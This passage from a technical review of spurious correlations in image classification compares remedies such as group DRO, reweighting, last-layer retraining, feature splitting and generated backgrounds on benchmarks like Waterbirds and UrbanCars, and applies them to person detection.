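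The combination was usually close to the better of the two, and sometimes above it. Janouskova and colleagues note that part of the gain on ordinary images may come simply from combining two predictions. They also tested SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text. Using only the object lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 77.2%, and the combination raised it to 82.4%. With a much larger supervised network, the combination scored 89.3% on ImageNet, below the 90.1% for whole images. They attribute this drop to poorly placed crops, since using the correct label to find the object raised the combined score to 90.3%.

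RCOR doesn't guarantee the proposed standard. If there is only one candidate box, the objectness scores cancel and RCOR uses the more confident prediction. A 95% confident "no person" prediction from the whole image would therefore override a 90% confident "person" prediction from the crop. Something like this seems to have happened with the generated dogs, where results were 11 points worse with the whole image added than with the object alone.

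Under a stricter rule, a person detector could accept any crop that scores above 80%, reject any that scores below 20%, and use the scene only for those in between. The scene could then no longer make the detector reject a high-scoring figure or detect a person in an empty street, but the detector would still mistake the mannequin for a person.

The rule would also work only if the first stage put a box around the person. RCOR was tested on image classification, where it can fall back on the whole image if it finds no useful crop. In *ContextShift*, detectors often failed to place a reasonable box around an object in an unfamiliar scene. The box-proposal stage would therefore need its own recall-gap test, because a person it missed would never reach the classifier.

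## What reduces reliance on context, and at what cost?

Judging the object and the scene separately limits the influence of context during prediction. Most remedies instead apply during training and try to reduce how much a single network learns from the surroundings.

### Collecting, repeating and weighting images

The obvious remedy is to collect the photographs that the dataset lacks. In the invented dataset, adding 300 photographs of people away from buildings and 300 of buildings without people would bring all four groups to 400 images, so a building would no longer be evidence of a person. New photographs also add new people, poses and lighting.

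Resampling and reweighting make do with the existing images. Resampling either shows the model each rare image four times as often or throws away 300 images from each large group. Reweighting keeps every image but multiplies its loss by

$$w_g=\frac{N}{4n_g}$$

where *N* is the total number of images and $n_g$ is the size of the image's group. A "both" image gets a weight of 0.625 and a "person only" image gets 2.5, so it counts four times as much. With these weights, the rule "person if building" is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

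Weighting groups equally can give a few pictures extreme weights. The Waterbirds training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). Each of those 56 pictures would count about 62 times as much as a picture of a landbird on land, and together they would carry a quarter of the total training weight.

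### Training for the worst group

Fixed weights depend only on the size of a group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method that reduced errors on NOOCH somewhat and on Waterbirds a lot, adjusts the weights to whichever group the model currently handles worst. It looks for the model parameters *θ* that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

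Here $D_g$ is the set of images in group *g*, and $\ell$ is the loss on image *x* with label *y*, so the expectation is the group's average loss. The weights $q_g$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, and the model is trained to reduce that loss.

In practice the weights shift gradually. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, write the update as

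$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and *η* is a step size, which they set to 0.01. Suppose the loss is 1.2 for "person only", 0.6 for "building only" and 0.1 for the other two groups, and all four weights start at 25%. If the losses stayed the same for 100 updates, the weights would become 45%, 25%, 15% and 15%. In real training the "person only" loss would fall, and weight would move elsewhere.

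Wrong labels can also cause a high loss. Visual Wake Words labels a street with distant pedestrians "no person". If many "building only" images contained such pedestrians, the group's loss would stay high. Group DRO could then keep raising the group's weight and teach the model to ignore small pedestrians near buildings.

Group DRO also has difficulty with large networks because, as Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, such a network can fit its training set perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing left to improve, even though the network still fails on new images from the rare groups. They prevented such a close fit by ending training early or penalising large parameters more heavily than usual. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and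 one language task, and average accuracy stayed high.

The gain from group DRO depends on how researchers tune it. Yadav and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 91.6% for group DRO and 70.8% for standard training, while Roder and Schweighofer measured 82.2% and 74.9%. Part of the difference may be because Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so that they didn't need the background labels. If so, some of group DRO's advantage comes from having group labels for validation as well as for training.

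Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes less compute because it retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small balanced set of images. It assumes that the network has already learned to recognise the bird but gives the background too much weight in its prediction. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a simple version of DFR with a balanced set of 532 images and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 89.7%.

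But reweighting cannot help a group that has no training images. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with standard training, 27.6% with group DRO and 15.1% with DFR.

### Separate features for unusual photographs

Singh and colleagues changed how the network stores what it learns. They chose which pairs of objects to treat using the bias score described earlier, which divides a classifier's average confidence in an object when a companion is present by its average confidence when the companion is absent. For COCO-Stuff, they considered only companions that appear in at least 20% of the images with the object, and kept the 20 pairs with the highest scores. A person is the companion in nine of these pairs but is never the object being recognized. Buildings appear once, as the companion of clocks.

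The score varies a lot from one trained network to another. For skis and people, it was 2.28 in the original study and 2.21 in the replication by Kim and colleagues. For tennis rackets and people, it was 4.15 and 1.26, and for baseball gloves and people, it was 339 and 31. Each of these objects appears without a person in fewer than 30 training images, so the average confidence without a person is calculated from very few photographs.

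The network, a ResNet-50, summarises each image in 2,048 numbers, and its last layer multiplies these by weights to score each object. Singh and colleagues split the numbers into two halves, $x_o$ and $x_s$:

$$\text{score}=W_o^{\top}x_o+W_s^{\top}x_s$$

When a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces $x_s$ with its average over the last ten batches and leaves $W_s$ unchanged, so the network has to learn to recognise the skis from $x_o$. For all other images, and for every image after training, it uses both halves. The method also gives the rare images more weight, based on the square root of the ratio of images with a person to images without one. Skis appear with a person in 2,180 images and without one in 29, so each of the 29 gets a weight of about 8.7.

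The researchers ran two tests for each pair. The exclusive test contains photographs of the object without its companion, and the co-occurring test contains photographs of the two together. Both also include all the photographs without the object. The table gives mean average precision over the 20 pairs. Singh and colleagues also proposed the overlap penalty, which discourages the network from using the same part of the picture for both objects.

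| Training | Exclusive, original | Exclusive, replication | Co-occurring, original | Co-occurring, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Without images that show both | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |
| Tenfold weight on rare images | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Overlap penalty | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |

Tenfold weights helped with unusual photographs but lowered the score on usual ones by 5 points or more. Feature splitting achieved most of that gain and lowered the score on usual photographs by only 0.2 points. The replication confirmed this, though it got a very different result for removing the images that show both objects. It also confirmed the gain on UnRel, a collection of images of objects in unusual places, where the score rose from 43.0 to 49.9, compared with 42.0 to 52.1 in the original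 study. On a dataset of animal attributes, the original study reported a gain of 1.4 points on the exclusive test, but the replication found a loss of 0.3.

The replication also shows that the method is sensitive to its settings. Feature splitting without the extra weight scored 23.6 on the exclusive test, slightly below standard training, and the extra weight alone scored 24.0. The two together scored 28.1. Giving $x_o$ 256 or 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers, instead of half, removed the gain.

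Feature splitting improved average precision but changed few yes-or-no answers. Among photographs of a skateboard without a person, Kim and colleagues found one that feature splitting classified correctly and standard training did not, and 11 that both misclassified. For microwaves without ovens, the numbers were 3 and 131.

Neither study applied the method to person detection. With buildings as the companion, it would give special treatment to images that show a person without a building, but not to images that show a building without a person. It therefore targets missed people and does not directly address false alarms on empty streets.

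### Making the missing images

Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing combinations from the training images. A small network learns to separate birds from backgrounds, which for Waterbirds took only 287 examples, labelled to show which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the bird. A second network fills the holes that the birds leave. The method then pastes each bird, slightly resized, shifted or rotated, onto backgrounds taken at random from both classes. The quality of the filling mattered little, since even filling the holes with the image's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points. Failing to detect part of the bird lowered it more, presumably because pieces of the bird stayed in the background.

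Yadav and colleagues instead use an image generator to draw four new backgrounds, such as a lake or a forest, around each object. They first train the network to represent the same object similarly on different backgrounds, and then train it with group DRO.

SAGE works without background labels. Luo and colleagues group the images of each class by visual similarity, train an image generator to imitate each cluster, and generate more images of the rare clusters. They then retrain the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images. One of their tests is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where only 6% of the blond people are men.

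The table compares each method with standard training in the same study. The AutoBackSwap results use the version of Waterbirds without mismatched training images. Spurious Vehicles is a generated dataset of four vehicle types in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes.

| Method and test | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap, Waterbirds | 33.4% | 92.2% | 68.4% | 95.1% |
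| AutoBackSwap, Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.2% | 37.9% | 95.3% |
| New backgrounds, Waterbirds | 70.8% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 95.4% |
| New backgrounds, MetaShift | 61.3% | 81.7% | 73.9% | 82.6% |
| New backgrounds, NICO++ | 74.9% | 87.4% | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| SAGE, Waterbirds | 73.2% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 93.5% |
| SAGE, CelebA | 44.6% | 85.7% | 95.5% | 90.1% |
| SAGE, MetaShift | 64.2% | 79.1% | 77.4% | 82.3% |

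The gain doesn't always come from the new images. On Waterbirds, group DRO with generated backgrounds but without the matching step reached 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO alone. On NICO++, their full method beat DFR by only 0.1 points. SAGE's generated training images raised worst-group accuracy by 4 to 6 points, and the rest of the gain came from retraining the last layer.

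The content of the generated images also matters. When Luo and colleagues added the same number of images from an ordinary generator, prompting it only with "a photo of" the class, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5% on Waterbirds and barely changed on CelebA. A generator that hasn't learned the rare combinations will probably produce mostly common ones.

The evidence for AutoBackSwap is strongest when the rare groups are completely missing. Its results on generated pictures of dogs were less consistent. In the easiest version of that test, it scored 88.9% on the worst group, compared with 89.1% for standard training. In the hardest version, it scored 64.3%, compared with 51.3%.

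Background swapping would need a change before it could be used to train a person presence classifier. Every Waterbirds image contains a bird, so both classes have something to cut out and paste. Images without a person have no equivalent object, so only the "person" images would have cut edges, and a model could learn that cut edges mean "person". SPIRE's rebalancing addresses the same problem by making edited images for both labels. Pasting dogs, postboxes and bicycles into the "no person" images might also work.

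### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

Street scenes can contain many misleading cues, while Waterbirds has only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for testing models on two at once. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object next to them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, in the same proportions. Both cues are therefore misleading in only 0.25% of the training images.

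Li and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. They saw a similar effect in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to the test images lowered a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A version trained to rely less on texture gained 52 points on cartons, which suggests it relied more on the watermark than the standard network did. But its overall accuracy fell by less, which suggests the opposite.

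The same thing could happen with buildings and trees. Suppose each appears in 80% of images with a person and 20% of images without one, independently of the other. A model that already recognises buildings has an average loss of 0.50, and learning to recognise trees would lower it to 0.37. If reweighting breaks the link between buildings and people, buildings no longer help, and learning to recognise trees lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.50. Reweighting therefore increases the reduction in loss from learning trees by about half, from 0.13 to 0.19.

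This doesn't happen if trees predict people only because trees tend to stand near buildings, as in the earlier eight-group example. In that case, balancing buildings also removes the link between trees and people. Engineers therefore need to count both cues together before choosing what to balance.

If building and tree are each linked to the person label, the remedy has to balance all eight combinations of person, building and tree. With 1,000 images and 80% links, the smallest groups have 20 images each, and each of those images must count 16 times as much as one from the largest groups. With 95% links, as in UrbanCars, the smallest groups would have one or two images, so the only realistic choice would be to collect or generate more.

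*Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find such combinations automatically. The method, ConBias, draws a graph in which each class and each labelled object is a point, and each line records how many images contain the two items it connects. It then looks for sets of up to four objects that appear with every class but much more often with one than another, and generates images to even out the numbers. In Waterbirds, it found the expected imbalances, such as beach and ocean appearing more often with waterbirds, and also found that men and women appear mostly with landbirds.

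On UrbanCars, the researchers measured how far accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading, compared with a test that had the same mix as the training set.

| Images added to the training set | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 points | 21.5 points | 54.8 points |
| For backgrounds only | 5.0 | 19.4 | 38.0 |
| For objects only | 6.3 | 19.2 | 47.3 |
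| For each separately | 5.6 | 23.2 | 47.6 |
| For combinations (ConBias) | 6.0 | 18.4 | 41.4 |

Adding images for backgrounds alone didn't increase reliance on the object here, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But adding images for each cue separately slightly worsened the object gap. No version came close to solving the problem when both cues were misleading, and the best result in that case came from correcting backgrounds alone.

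ConBias needs labels for every object it considers, and the number of label combinations grows exponentially with the number of labels. COCO-Stuff has suitable labels for buildings, trees and people. The researchers' closest test to person detection was a task about the gender of people in COCO photographs, where accuracy on a balanced test rose only from 58.5% to 58.8%. They attribute this to the small number of added images. Adding more images improved accuracy further, up to about 1,000 images, after which it declined.

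### Paying in accuracy and labels

Surroundings help on ordinary images, so a model that stops using them may do worse there. On CelebA, SAGE gained 41 points on the worst group but lost 5.4 points on average. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used.

The second model in the invented table scored 94.3% overall, with 98% and 99% on the two common groups but 70% on "person only" and 85% on "building only". Suppose a remedy brings all four groups to 92%. Overall accuracy on the original mix drops by 2.3 points. If *s* is the share of images from the common groups, and the two groups within each pair are equally large, the original model's accuracy is

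$$98.5s+77.5(1-s)$$

which equals 92 when *s* is about 0.69. The remedied model is therefore more accurate wherever fewer than 69% of the images show the usual combinations. A city-centre camera might stay above that figure, while a camera in a park would probably fall below it.

The other main drawback is the need for labels. Group DRO requires each training image to be labelled for whether it contains a building, which is easy with COCO-Stuff but would be a huge job for Wake Vision's millions of images. DFR can work with a few hundred labelled images, and AutoBackSwap with a few hundred rough outlines. SAGE avoids labels but depends on its clusters matching the misleading cue. On Waterbirds, 93.7% of images were in a cluster dominated by their own kind of background, compared with 72.5% on MetaShift. In photographs of people, the clusters could just as easily follow clothing, pose or the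 number of people.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

A method that works on one benchmark may not work on another, and one that works for birds may not work for people. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published scores for 22 methods in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* and found that results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. But DFR was almost the best on NICO++ in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues. The two studies seem to use different versions of NICO++, because standard training scored 74.9% on the worst group in one, while the best method in the other scored only 37.8%.

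Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To judge similarity, they measure how much a correlation interferes with a task:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst group's labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst group's labels}\mid\text{standard model})}$$

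A high *K* means that reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, which implies that the correlation caused much of the difficulty. *K* was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was −0.47 for NICO++, where something other than the correlation seems to make the task hard. One benchmark of ImageNet backgrounds failed all three tests.

Simple methods were the most dependable across the benchmarks. Reweighting, resampling, group DRO and retraining the classifier on balanced classes all achieved high worst-group accuracy with little variation.

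The researchers also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Of these benchmarks, it comes closest to testing buildings and trees as context. Plain reweighting did best on it, with a worst-group accuracy of 90.5%. For a new dataset, the researchers recommend calculating *K* and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest value. On six of eight datasets, this worked better than the usual practice of choosing the method with the best overall average. It failed on Citybirds, which has the same *K* as Waterbirds. The method that did best on Waterbirds, which blends pairs of training images, scored 88.5% on Citybirds, compared with 89.5% for group DRO.

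Calculating *K* for a person presence classifier would require a standard model, a reweighted one and test photographs from all four groups. If *K* were close to zero, as it might be if most people were missed because they were small, better images of small people would probably help more than any of these remedies.
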